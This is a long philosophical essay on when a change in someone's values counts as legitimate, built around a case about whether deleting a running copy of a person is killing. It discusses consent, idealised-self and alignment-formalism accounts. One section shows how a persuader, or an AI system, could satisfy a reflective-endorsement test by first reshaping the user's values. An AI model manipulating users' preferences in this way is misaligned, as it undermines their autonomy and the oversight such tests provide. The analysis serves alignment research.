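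Christman's test is the first one here that can give different results for the two versions of Mara's case. In version A, she learns that a friend came across an argument, believed it and passed it on, which gives her little to resent. In version B, she learns about the 1,000 arguments. If she feels cheated, her value fails the test. But she may instead reason that deletion is harmless, so a man who searched for the most convincing way to show it did her a favour. Before she read his text, she would have described the same search as an attempt to talk her into condoning a killing. Like the widow, she is using her new value to judge how she acquired it.

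One could improve the test by hiding the conclusion from Mara. Someone could ask her whether she would trust a moral view that she had acquired from the most persuasive of 1,000 commissioned arguments, without telling her which view it was. She could then answer from beliefs about people and arguments that she has held all along, and neither her old opinion about copies nor her new one would bias her answer.

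### Asking the earlier self

If the new self can't judge the change impartially, perhaps the old self could judge it instead, but that test has problems too. It rules out the change in the kind woman, who would have been horrified to learn what the manipulators had planned, but it gives the wrong answer for Alice, who consented. It also condemns many changes that most people admire. The racist in Dietrich and List's example, who drops his racism after befriending a neighbour, would have refused if asked beforehand. So would Saul of Tarsus, who in the biblical story was travelling to Damascus to arrest Christians when he became one.

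The person whose values will change often can't give informed consent. A five-year-old can't consent to the values that twelve years of school will give her. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests that adults are sometimes in a similar position. She asks her readers to imagine having the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say it is wonderful and they would never go back, but they are judging it as vampires. A human can't know what being a vampire is like, or whether she will still care about the same things afterwards. Prospective parents have the same problem. If a value change were legitimate only when the person had given informed consent to the resulting values, hardly any parent's new devotion to a child would be legitimate.

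Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a less demanding kind of advance approval. A man who is bored by jazz may suspect that his friends hear something in it that he can't. He spends several weeks going to concerts and listening attentively, and comes to love it. He couldn't have endorsed this love at the start, because he didn't yet know what he would be endorsing. But he had what Callard calls a proleptic reason, based on a partial, anticipatory grasp of something good. Callard argues that a person can move rationally, a step at a time, between the old and new values that Paul sees as separated by a gap.

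Many students acquire their values this way, and so do converts who were already looking for a faith. But Mara had never suspected that copies might be expendable, and she wasn't trying to become someone who thought so. If legitimacy required aspiration, even a good argument couldn't legitimately change the values of a reader it surprised.

Whether the earlier self would have agreed depends on what she is asked to agree to. If the friend in version A had asked Mara for permission to make her indifferent to deletion, she would have said no. If he had asked whether she would like to hear a case against her view, and to follow it if she found it sound, she might well have said yes. She would then be agreeing to a procedure, which she can do without foreseeing the result. She might also have agreed to hear a friend's argument but declined to read one that a stranger had selected for its effect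 on her. Alice's case is still a reason for caution about relying on such agreement, because she agreed to both the procedure and the outcome.

Combining the tests, so that both the earlier and the later self must approve, gives the right result in some cases but not others. The kind woman's case fails because her earlier self objects, and Alice's because her later self does. The jazz lover passes, as does a mother who wanted a child and is glad she had one. But Saul and the reformed racist still fail, because the self that most needed changing can block the change. An addict who planned her addiction and never regrets it still passes. If both selves have to approve of the conclusion, Mara's new value is illegitimate even in version A. If they have to approve only of the procedure, it is probably legitimate in A, and in B it depends on what each self thinks of the persuader's method.

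### Being able to stop

Ammann's account concerns the process by which values change. She borrows the term "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution gained its power and exercises it, whatever one thinks of its decisions. A person needs values to judge whether a new value is good, and the change has altered the ones they would use. Ammann therefore asks how far the person determined the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

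She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is the attentive listener described above, and he could have given up at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. She may have chosen to attend her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods undermined her control over what followed. Finley watches videos about jazz because a recommendation system keeps supplying them, and is obsessed within weeks. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley had no prior interest in jazz, the system did more to raise its owner's revenue than to broaden its users' interests, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann, who offers her account as a starting point, finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

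Mara resembles Daniel in that she could have stopped reading, and Finley in that someone else chose what she read. In version B she also had less control than she thought, because she didn't know the one fact that might have made her ask for the other 999 arguments. So Ammann's account gives some reason to rate version B below version A, though it doesn't establish how far below.

A commenter on her proposal raised a difficulty about whose control counts. Imagine that someone offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes, and that each pill makes him one per cent more like a mass murderer. One pill might seem worth taking for the good the money could do, but it would make him slightly readier to take a second, and each further pill would have the same effect. Foreseeing this, he might sign a legally binding agreement not to take more than one. His later self might then want a second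 pill and resent the agreement. The agreement was fully self-determined, yet it works by taking away the later Gandhi's ability to change course.

Another commenter compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might have good reason to commit herself to such a change even though she couldn't reverse it once it had begun. Ammann acknowledged the force of this argument but still preferred to keep legitimacy as the criterion, accepting that it would rule out some changes for the better. Gandhi's agreement is less troubling than a vow never to reconsider anything, because it blocks only one particular decline and leaves the rest of his life open. Still, "self-determination" doesn't specify which of a person's successive selves should decide, and endorsement has the same problem.

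### Eight ways to keep score

The same difficulty appears in mathematical form when engineers have to specify what an AI system should aim at. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that existing methods usually assume fixed preferences, and they build a model in which preferences can change. At each step *t* the world is in a state $s_t$ and the person in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers everything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and moods. The system takes an action $a_t$, and this may alter both. The number $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the value that a person in state $\theta$ puts on the step. Since different states can rate the same step differently, one has to decide whose ratings to add up. Over *H* steps, two of the options are

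$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

These correspond to endorsement by the earlier self and by the later one.

Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. In his natural state he rates being shown it at −100, but once it has convinced him he rates it at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so converting him produces a net gain from the third step on.

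Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If he ever became one, he would hate it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules:

| Rule | Whose ratings count | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Converting Bob, if he will enjoy the result for long enough |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converting Bob even if there is only one step |
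| Initial | The person's at the start | Keeping Bob a conspiracy theorist if he began as one, and making Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | Making Derek a poet; it gives up on helping anyone's values improve beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, provided that preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system | Help that leaves preferences alone, which in most of the examples means doing nothing |
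| Myopic | The person's at the present step only | Clickbait, which pleases now and costs trust later |
| Privileged | Those of one state that somebody has picked as correct | Whatever that state favours, including changes that lead away from it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state the person could reach | Only what none of these states rates below inaction |

Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule themselves. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ the policy of doing nothing, and $EU_\theta$ the total that a person in state $\theta$ would expect from a policy. Then $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if

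$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Among the policies that satisfy this, the system picks one that it can't improve for any state without making things worse for another. This rule is stricter than approval by both selves because it also gives a veto to selves the person could have become but didn't. The conspiracy theorist Bob could become has a veto even if nobody ever shows Bob a video. Since that Bob and the natural one want opposite things, the system can only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues regard this conservatism as the rule's main weakness, and conclude that all eight rules either encourage undesirable influence or are too risk-averse.

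The initial rule and ParetoUD would both forbid changing Mara's mind, and the final rule would allow it. None of the eight rules distinguishes her friend from the persuader unless Mara herself minds how he chose the text, because in both versions she reads the same words and passes through the same states. Carroll and colleagues observe that the influence in Bob's example can seem desirable if one changes the story but keeps all the numbers. If the conspiracy videos were piano lessons, many people would be glad that somebody had persisted with Bob. So the ratings alone may not determine which rule is right. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent a preference about how one's preferences change. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) respond to such problems by giving up preferences as the target. They would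 hold an AI assistant to the standards of a good assistant, which people would have to negotiate and agree on.

### Shaping the judge

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, do include preferences about preference change. They have the system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five limits on how it may affect her. One of these is reflective endorsement. Let $\tau$ be the whole trajectory, the record of what the system did and of how the world, the person's beliefs and her preferences developed, and let $\theta_T$ be her preferences at the end. Then

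$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T)$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures her dissatisfaction as she looks back. It is high if she would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. A policy passes if $J_{\text{refl}}$ stays within a tolerance, $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$.

A persuader can pass this test by influencing $\theta_T$. Suppose the persuader in version B runs a storage service and wants Mara's permission to delete one of two running copies of her brother. The copy is either kept or deleted. Set the tolerance at 2, and let her dissatisfaction with each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10, be as follows.

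| Mara's values at the end | Copy kept | Copy deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Old: deletion is killing | 0 | 10 |
| New: deletion is harmless | 3 | 0 |

If he deletes the copy and leaves Mara's values alone, the score is 10 and he fails. If he sends her the argument first and then deletes the copy, the score is 0 and he passes. Once he has persuaded her, even keeping the copy fails, because she now resents paying to store it. The trajectory includes the persuasion, so she could in principle object to it when she looks back. But she is assumed to be glad of it, and the scores are based on that assumption.

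Kanwal and Tran don't rely on this test alone, and some of their other limits would hinder the persuader. Inner coherence limits how much a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values may conflict. It would rule out changing Mara's opinion of deletion while leaving her thinking of herself as someone who protects copies, but a persuader who also changed the rest of her outlook to match would pass. Epistemic integrity forbids making a person's factual errors worse where her preferences depend on them, but it doesn't cover moral disagreement. The persuader told Mara nothing false about copies, so this limit applies only if she has formed a mistaken belief about where the text came from and her new value depends on it. Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping options open while it is unclear what the person wants. Deletion can't be undone, so this is a reason to keep the copy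 for now, though it might do little about the change in Mara's values.

Bounded influence is the limit that would stop him. It compares her expected preferences under his policy, $\pi$, with those under a baseline policy, $\pi_0$, and caps both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps:

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \leq \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for all } t, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \leq B$$

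Suppose the distance between Mara's old and new values is 1, and that without him she would have kept the old ones. If he moves her a quarter of the way each week for four weeks, her weekly distances from the old values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which add up to 2.5. With a budget *B* of 1, he exceeds it in the third week. As written, the cap on each step, which Kanwal and Tran describe as a limit on speed, applies to her total distance from the baseline at that moment, so he couldn't avoid it by going slowly.

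With the same baseline, the friend in version A also exceeds the budget, as does the neighbour who cured a man of his racism. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient where a person's existing course already contains harms such as discrimination or addiction, and for education they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. But if we compare the persuader with an honest friend who would have shown Mara the same argument, she ends up with the same values either way, so the gap is zero at every step and the persuader passes.

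## Can an idealised version of the person decide which changes are legitimate?

Mara would have refused the change before it happened and is glad of it now, but both times she judges by the values she has at that moment. A better judge might be an idealised Mara who knew every relevant fact, had all the time she needed and made no mistakes in reasoning. On this proposal, a change of values is legitimate if it brings a person closer to what her idealised version would value.

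Under this test, unlike actual endorsement, a change can be legitimate even if the earlier self would have blocked it, as with the racist's change of heart, and illegitimate even if the later self welcomes it, as with the kind woman's transformation into a killer. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that people's motives often change as they learn more, apparently for the better. A thirsty man no longer wants his drink once he hears that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it on learning that the man is the defence lawyer and not the accused. In both cases new facts correct a mistake about what would satisfy a concern the person already had. The proposal extends this familiar idea to final values, where it is less obvious what more information would do.

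### Advisers who know more

Norlin (1995) summarises the underlying theory. We find a person's good by asking what she would choose for her own life if she could fully understand and imagine her circumstances and the lives open to her. Philosophers call this better-informed self an ideal adviser.

In Peter Railton's version, from 1986, the test is what the adviser would want the actual person to want in her real situation. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to want clear liquids. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would want to want it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. Michael Smith argued in the 1990s that a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do. He considers a man who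 has lost at squash and is so angry that he might hit his opponent. The man's fully rational self, after the same defeat, would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the angry man to leave the court.

Railton, Lewis and Smith were explaining what a person's good, values and reasons consist in, respectively, so using an adviser to test changes of values is a further step. All three appeal to an improved version of the person rather than an unrelated sage. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the ends by which we judge someone's life shouldn't be completely alien to her own.

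AI researchers took up the idea because nobody can write down a complete list of human values for a machine to follow. The encyclopedia entry *Indirect normativity* defines the approach as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published in 2004. He begins with a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so anyone who wants to help him should hand him B. Yudkowsky would have the machine go much further and work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold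 back where they conflict. People's wishes would also govern how the machine extrapolates.

Nobody can carry out this idealisation. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but said he didn't think it was an adequate solution. So at present, an idealised self could at most define which changes are legitimate, and people would have to guess what she would decide.

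Oddly, the definition also gives the same verdict on versions A and B of Mara's case, because the verdict depends only on where a change leads, and her friend and the persuader lead her to the same place. If the idealised Mara would think deletion harmless, then the persuader moved her in the right direction, even though he would have sent her a fallacy just as readily. His method still matters to anyone who doesn't know what the idealised Mara would think, because it affects the chance that he moved her the right way.

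### Choosing how to idealise

Most accounts of idealised reflection require the person to make her values consistent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why someone who doesn't believe in objective moral truth should do this rather than follow her gut in each case. A scientist prefers simple theories that fit the data because she hopes they are true, but someone who doesn't believe in objective moral truth can't hope that her values are true.

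Carlsmith once leaned towards the view that an idealised self determines what a person should value, but he has raised several doubts about it. One is that a blow to the head could also change Mara's values, so a defender has to explain which changes to her count as improvements and which merely produce somebody else. If her values were written down somewhere in her brain, we could require the idealising procedure to leave them as they are, but then we could also read them directly, without idealising her.

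Mara could know everything about copies and still be torn between pity for the one about to be deleted and the thought that nobody will be missing afterwards. More facts may not tell her which of these to follow. It is also unclear what full information includes, so giving it to her may not be a neutral way to improve her. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would turn her into one too. If she has to read it to be fully informed, her idealised self is an egoist. If she may skip it, someone has already decided that the book corrupts its readers rather than enlightening them.

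Yudkowsky's proposal allows the person to choose the procedure herself, but she may be as undecided about how to reflect as about what to value, and she may choose badly. A member of a sect might want a procedure that never exposes him to doubts. The rest of us would say that he wouldn't want this if he were better informed, but that puts our judgement in place of his. Letting her present preferences decide also makes them immune to criticism, which isn't how people normally treat them. Someone who finds that her favourite way of reflecting would make her lose a value she cherishes can take this as a reason to distrust the procedure.

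If her idealised self chooses the procedure instead, the definition is circular, because we need the procedure to find out who that self is. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to decide by using the best voting rule. If we accepted any procedure that the resulting person would approve of, we would also have to accept a competent brainwasher's methods.

The idealisation also has no natural stopping point. Suppose we define Mara's idealised values as whatever ten copies of her would agree on after a thousand years of thought. A hundred copies might catch a mistake that the ten missed, and after another thousand years the copies might find an objection to all of it. Where we stop matters because the procedure is supposed to fix what counts as right for her, so any remaining mistakes become part of the standard. It wouldn't matter if we only wanted better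 advice than Mara can give herself today.

### The same two essays in a different order

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher trained in philosophy, objects that no one version of a person has a special claim to be the idealised one, and that different ways of defining it could lead to very different ethical beliefs. Even the order in which a person encounters the arguments can be enough to produce such differences.

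Suppose Tomas has no opinion about deleting copies, and two copies of him start out identical. Each will read two essays. One, "Pattern", argues that a person survives as long as someone still has her memories and character. It says people feel horror at deletion only because, until recently, death always ended both. The other, "Stream", argues that every running copy has its own stream of experience, that ending one for good is killing, and that memories stored elsewhere are only a record of the victim.

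Either essay would convince a reader who has no view, but accepting one gives the reader a way to dismiss the other. Readers who accept "Pattern" attribute the appeal of "Stream" to that outdated horror, while those who accept "Stream" think "Pattern" mistakes the record for the person.

| View before reading | After reading "Pattern" | After reading "Stream" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Deletion is harmless | Deletion is killing |
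| Deletion is harmless | Deletion is harmless | Deletion is harmless |
| Deletion is killing | Deletion is killing | Deletion is killing |

The copy who reads "Pattern" first concludes that deletion is harmless, and the copy who reads "Stream" first concludes that it is killing. Both have read the same pages by then, and rereading them changes neither one's mind. Each also approves of how he reached his view. The first is glad that he understood the horror of deletion before an essay could play on it, and the second is glad that he knew what a person was before anyone offered him a substitute for one.

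If idealised reflection means considering all the arguments, Tomas has two idealised selves, who disagree about which changes are legitimate. With ten unrelated questions of this kind, he would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, idealised selves.

A natural remedy is for him to suspend judgement until he has read both essays. This seems fairer, though he might then remain undecided or settle on whichever essay suits his mood. The remedy also works only because there are just two essays and someone has told him so. A person reflecting on everything would never reach the end of the arguments, and some of the early ones would affect how she assessed the rest.

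Nobody can directly test whether real people would diverge like this. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai thinks the outcome could plausibly depend on the order of the arguments, or even on whether the person had a cup of coffee before starting. Carlsmith says he doesn't know, but guesses that reflection is fairly sensitive to its starting point.

Ngo has a further reason to doubt that reflection would produce a single tidy result. Most people think it is terrible to kill a child and fine not to have one. Yet many also think human extinction would be terrible even if it happened because people stopped having children. He suspects that no simple and precise theory fits all such convictions, and that we may have to give up wanting one. An idealised self might agree, and would then have no complete set of values to report.

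### Whether the adviser still speaks for her

Even a single idealised self might be so changed that the actual person had no reason to listen to her. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices such as the one between a religious and a secular life. Each life would make the chooser a different person, with different loves and hates, and it is hard to see how to compare them. An ideal adviser is supposed to be able to compare them because she knows what living each one is like. But living by an unquestioned faith partly involves never having lived without one, and someone with vivid memories of a contented secular life can't have that experience. If we wipe her memory before each life and restore it at the end, we still have to decide how she should weigh memories of being two people who would have disapproved of each other.

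Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable. One of his reasons, which Murphy (1999) quotes, is that the limitations the theory removes help shape our capacity to value things as we do. Courage matters to people who can be hurt, and much of what we value in a promise depends on not knowing what the other person will do. A being without these limits might understand such values perfectly but no longer share them.

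Carlsmith illustrates how far an idealised self could be from the original by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light between tiny mirrors. The machines probably aren't conscious, and he can't explain their appeal to the original Carlsmith, except to say that it is a little like happiness. The idealised version warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake. The original has no way to tell whether this version has discovered something valuable or gone wrong.

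According to Beaulieu (1997), Rosati holds that the judgements of our fully informed selves lack authority for us, because the theory identifies a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. A timid woman, for example, may wish she were brave. Beaulieu replies that we can count a person's ideals among her motives, so that the adviser starts from them too. This answers the case of the timid woman but helps less with the galaxy-sized adviser, who may have started from the right ideals and outgrown them. Railton's requirement that the adviser consider the person in her actual situation doesn't remove the difficulty, since a changed adviser would still use her changed values to decide what is good for someone in that situation.

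### Smaller steps and wider agreement

Christiano, replying to Carlsmith, accepts that idealisation doesn't work as a definition of what is good but defends it as a rule of thumb. We can make a small improvement that we are confident about, such as removing the threat of a disaster that leaves no time to think, and let the improved self choose the next one, without specifying the final self. Each self only has to trust a successor very like her. He adds that the rule stops being useful once the most obvious problems are fixed, and that even the simple steps depend on values.

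Small steps make each successor easier to understand, but errors can accumulate. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a mistake that the next self can't see and no later self corrects, the chance of having no mistakes after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The case of Gandhi and his pills is worse, because each dose makes him more willing to approve of the next. Christiano's method works best if later selves can notice and undo earlier errors, which is a reason to prefer reversible changes.

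Someone worried about order-dependence can hope that reflection converges, so that different procedures and orders lead to roughly the same values. Convergence would be evidence that something more stable than the order decides the outcome. Suppose ten copies of Tomas read the essays in random order and all reach the same view. If the order alone decides the outcome, as it does in the table, the chance of this is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. If the chance is 0.9 when something more stable in Tomas decides it, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 × 512, or about 460, in favour of the stable explanation.

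The stable feature that makes the copies agree could still be a weakness. If all ten copies find the same bad argument irresistible, they will agree just as reliably. Their agreement won't help to distinguish insight from a shared error, because their judgements have a common cause and so don't count as ten independent observations.

Partial agreement among a person's idealised versions may be enough for some verdicts. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, however much they differed about other things. Similarly, almost no idealised version of the kind woman would become a ruthless killer, whichever procedure we use to idealise her, so that change easily fails the test. The test gives no verdict on the deletion of copies, because plausible idealised versions of Tomas disagree about it.

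Lukas Gloor, who has written on reflection without moral realism, concludes that people can't avoid making choices of their own about how to reflect. He distinguishes the environment for reflection, which includes the time, experiments and advisers available, from the person's strategy for using it. A conservative strategy protects some convictions from the start. With an open-minded strategy, the person delays forming convictions until she has learned as much as possible, but she has to settle on something eventually, and Gloor thinks there is no obviously right moment for that. The environment also influences which values she ends up with. Someone who reflects for centuries in safety, with no suffering around her that needs urgent attention, may come to identify more with protecting a future utopia than with helping people in trouble now.

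Gloor's advice depends on what the person has to lose. Someone who is undecided, or who hasn't grasped the main alternatives, has good reason to stay open-minded, but someone who knows the alternatives well and is committed to one could lose something she cares about by deferring to a procedure whose result is partly arbitrary. This is sensible advice for a person planning her own reflection, but it doesn't settle whether Mara's change was legitimate, because a conservative strategy would protect whichever conviction she held when she adopted it. Before she read the argument, that was the conviction that deletion is killing, and now it is the conviction that deletion is harmless.

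### What it would mean to reflect and be wrong

Either copy of Tomas can have made a mistake only if there is something for him to be mistaken about. Moral realists hold that some things are worth valuing whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny it. Wei Dai's list divides the possibilities more finely, and he says he is uncertain which is right. Under each possibility, it means something different to say that someone's reflection has gone wrong.

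| Possibility | What a wrong outcome would be |
|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share the values those facts support | Values that depart from the facts |
| There are such facts, but they move only part of each mind, so most beings end up with a compromise | A moral part that departs from the facts; the rest may differ between individuals |
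| There are no such facts, but there is a correct way to turn a person's feelings and intuitions into consistent preferences | Preferences reached in an incorrect way, even if they are stable and she endorses them |
| There is no correct way, but each person's reflection converges | Values she would give up if she reflected further |
| Reflection diverges, though there are still facts about what is rational | No end point is wrong in itself |
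| There are no facts about what anyone should value or what is rational | Nothing, except by standards that someone has adopted |

An anti-realist who accepts one of the last two possibilities can still criticise Tomas if he got a fact wrong or broke a rule of reasoning that he himself accepts. If he did neither, she can say only that he reflected in a way she wouldn't choose to rely on. Carlsmith welcomes this conclusion. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort, from the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just one more fact for him to respond to. On this view, idealised selves are advisers whom a person can trust to different degrees. Mara can't use them to settle whether her change was legitimate, because she would first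 have to decide which of them to trust.

Realism does give her a standard. If deletion is killing, then the copy of Tomas who thinks it harmless is wrong, however long he reflects and however content he is with the result. But each copy believes the facts are on his side, and a third person judging between them must rely on her own moral reflection. We can use a clock to find out who is good at guessing the time, but nobody has an instrument that measures value.

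Realists sometimes reply that mathematics is similar, since we know a good deal about numbers though nobody observes them. But mathematicians can usually agree on whether each step of a proof follows, while the two copies of Tomas disagree about the premises. Some realists would look for convergence among careful thinkers instead, but only those who expect careful thinkers to find the truth can use that check. Other realists hold that even an idealised mind could miss the truth, so for them, whether deletion is killing would remain open even if all of Tomas's idealised selves agreed.

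## Why does endorsement count for less in unfamiliar circumstances?

Nobody tricked either copy of Tomas, but if there is a right answer about deletion, one of them endorsed a mistaken view. Endorsement is usually more reliable than this. When a man decides after some thought that he has neglected his mother, and is glad to have seen it, his gladness is a fair sign that he is right, because he has spent his life among mothers and sons and other people have corrected him when he misjudged such things. Nobody has had that sort of practice with people who can be copied, so endorsing a view about them is weaker evidence that the view is right.

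### A small region of good judgement

In 2018 Wei Dai argued that this problem is general. Programs that learn from examples often fail on inputs unlike those examples, and he saw no reason to expect human evaluation to be different. He had once supposed that human judgement fails only in a few rare cases, as software with bugs does. He came to think it more likely that people judge sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, which has edges that are hard to find and is surrounded by many situations they judge badly. If so, the fact that a situation is new is a reason to distrust someone's judgement of it, which would probably be sound if failures were rare.

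People could stay inside the region if their circumstances changed slowly enough for moral thinking to keep up. Dai feared that circumstances would change too fast, even if AI systems sincerely tried to help. Such systems could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such strange situations, that their values would stop applying or would give more or less random answers. They could also invent pleasures that some part of human motivation can't resist, of which video games and social media are milder examples. Some of this would happen without AI, but Dai expected AI to speed up invention more than the understanding of how to handle the inventions.

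The AI researcher Rohin Shah, summarising Dai's argument in the Alignment Newsletter, gave the example of a paradise in which everyone is always on pleasant drugs without side effects. People there would probably not check whether this was what they had wanted. If asked, they would presumably say they were very happy with it.

In Dai's most detailed example, a player in the future discovers that her computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. She has to decide whether she may switch it off. The answer may depend on whether she saves the game first, even if she never intends to resume it. If she can't save it, it may matter that she could recreate the same creatures from the number that fixed the game's random events, even if she doesn't plan to. It may also matter whether identical creatures are living in other copies of the game, either across the galaxy or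 on the same computer. She may owe the creatures protection from suffering, or happier lives than they would otherwise have. Leaving the game on could be a mistake too, because if switching it off is harmless, she is tying up resources that could do more good elsewhere.

One commenter answered with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects to the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives. Aaronson thinks deleting the last copy of a digital person should count as murder because it deprives everyone else of irreplaceable knowledge and experience. The commenter inferred that identical copies are expendable if somebody needs the resources, which is close to Mara's new view. The principle works well on ordinary cases. For example, burning the only manuscript of a novel is worse than burning a paperback.

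Dai then asked the commenter to imagine a universe that contains only two computers, each with a different creature living in it. The creatures have no contact, but one can press a button to blow up the other's computer and get a small reward. The creature with the button never had access to anything the other knew, so under this principle, pressing it deprives nobody. In a second version, the creature with the button can read the other's experiences, and the other is suffering terribly with no end in sight. Under the principle, it now shouldn't press the button, because the sufferer is a unique source of information. The commenter replied that he had never offered the principle as a rule for every imaginable case. But he had applied it to the game with some confidence, and nothing in the principle indicates where it stops being reliable.

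### Checking a value with the same equipment

Reflection may not correct these first reactions, because the questions we use to check a new view can also depend on familiar circumstances. When Mara reflects on her new view, she asks whether deletion leaves anybody worse off, whether her view fits what she believes about death, and whether the matter now seems clear to her. These were good questions as long as each person had one body. She could tell whether a death had left somebody worse off without first deciding whether the dead person was somebody. With two copies, she has to decide first whether the deleted copy was somebody, which is the point in dispute.

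Her sense of clarity also developed in ordinary life, where it is a fair sign of understanding because people who feel sure and are wrong often find out. But if Mara is wrong about deletion, she may never find out, because the surviving copy will greet her as usual.

Some of her checks still work in unfamiliar circumstances. She can notice that a step doesn't follow, or that she accepted a claim because she likes the person who made it. But an argument can pass those checks and still rest on a false premise about what matters. Comparing that premise with her other judgments may not reveal the error, because the same circumstances may have distorted both.

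Numbers can show the effect on the evidence, though the rates used here are illustrative because nobody has measured how often people endorse good and bad changes in their values. A change counts as good here if the person is right to hold the new value, by whatever standard one accepts. Her endorsement is then evidence about whether the change was good, just as the wet pavement was evidence about whether it had rained.

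Suppose that in familiar circumstances people endorse 90 per cent of good changes and 20 per cent of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so if a change was equally likely to be good or bad, endorsement raises the chance that it is good from 50 to 82 per cent. In unfamiliar circumstances people might endorse 60 per cent of good changes and 50 per cent of bad ones. The ratio is then 1.2, and endorsement raises the chance only to 55 per cent. The table also gives results for two other starting odds.

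| Chance that the change is good, before she endorses it | After she endorses it, familiar case | After she endorses it, unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 23% |
| 50% | 82% | 55% |
| 80% | 95% | 83% |

Mara may think as hard and feel as sure of the result in both cases. The ratios can still differ, because they depend on how often she would also have felt this way about a bad change. She can't make up the difference by thinking it over again. It would take nine independent endorsements with a ratio of 1.2 to outweigh one with a ratio of 4.5, and if she approves of the change on nine successive mornings, those approvals are not independent.

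Mara may also be unsure whether her circumstances are familiar. If she thinks the two cases equally likely, she should expect to endorse 75 per cent of good changes and 35 per cent of bad ones, so her endorsement raises the probability that a change is good from 50 to 68 per cent. Suspecting that she is out of her depth therefore weakens her endorsement as evidence about half as much as knowing it would. Dividing circumstances into only two cases is also too coarse. *Broadening the training set for alignment* makes the same point about neural networks, where it matters how far a case is from the training distribution. Mara has long experience of pain, so she can probably trust her view that nobody should torture a copy more than she can trust her view about deletion.

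None of this is evidence against Mara's new value, because a ratio near 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The same ratio applies to her old value, the belief that deletion is killing, because her earlier approval of it came from the same habits of judgement.

### Reasoning and gut feeling

Shah agreed that people's quick value judgements would probably go badly wrong outside present conditions. He doubted that explicit reasoning would too, because it allows people to notice what they don't know. Human reasoning has already coped with environments very unlike those in which it evolved, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture that hardly differs from the ones it learned from. He therefore thought the analogy between them was weaker than it looks.

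Dai replied that explicit reasoning may well reach the right judgement if people have enough time and can discuss the question with others who mean them well. But he said it is often wrong in the short and medium run, and that perhaps only the few people who are especially good at it would eventually reach the right judgement. He also thought it likely that some arguments fool human reasoning the way a doctored picture fools a classifier. Shah agreed on balance, but still thought the case less obvious for reasoning than for intuition.

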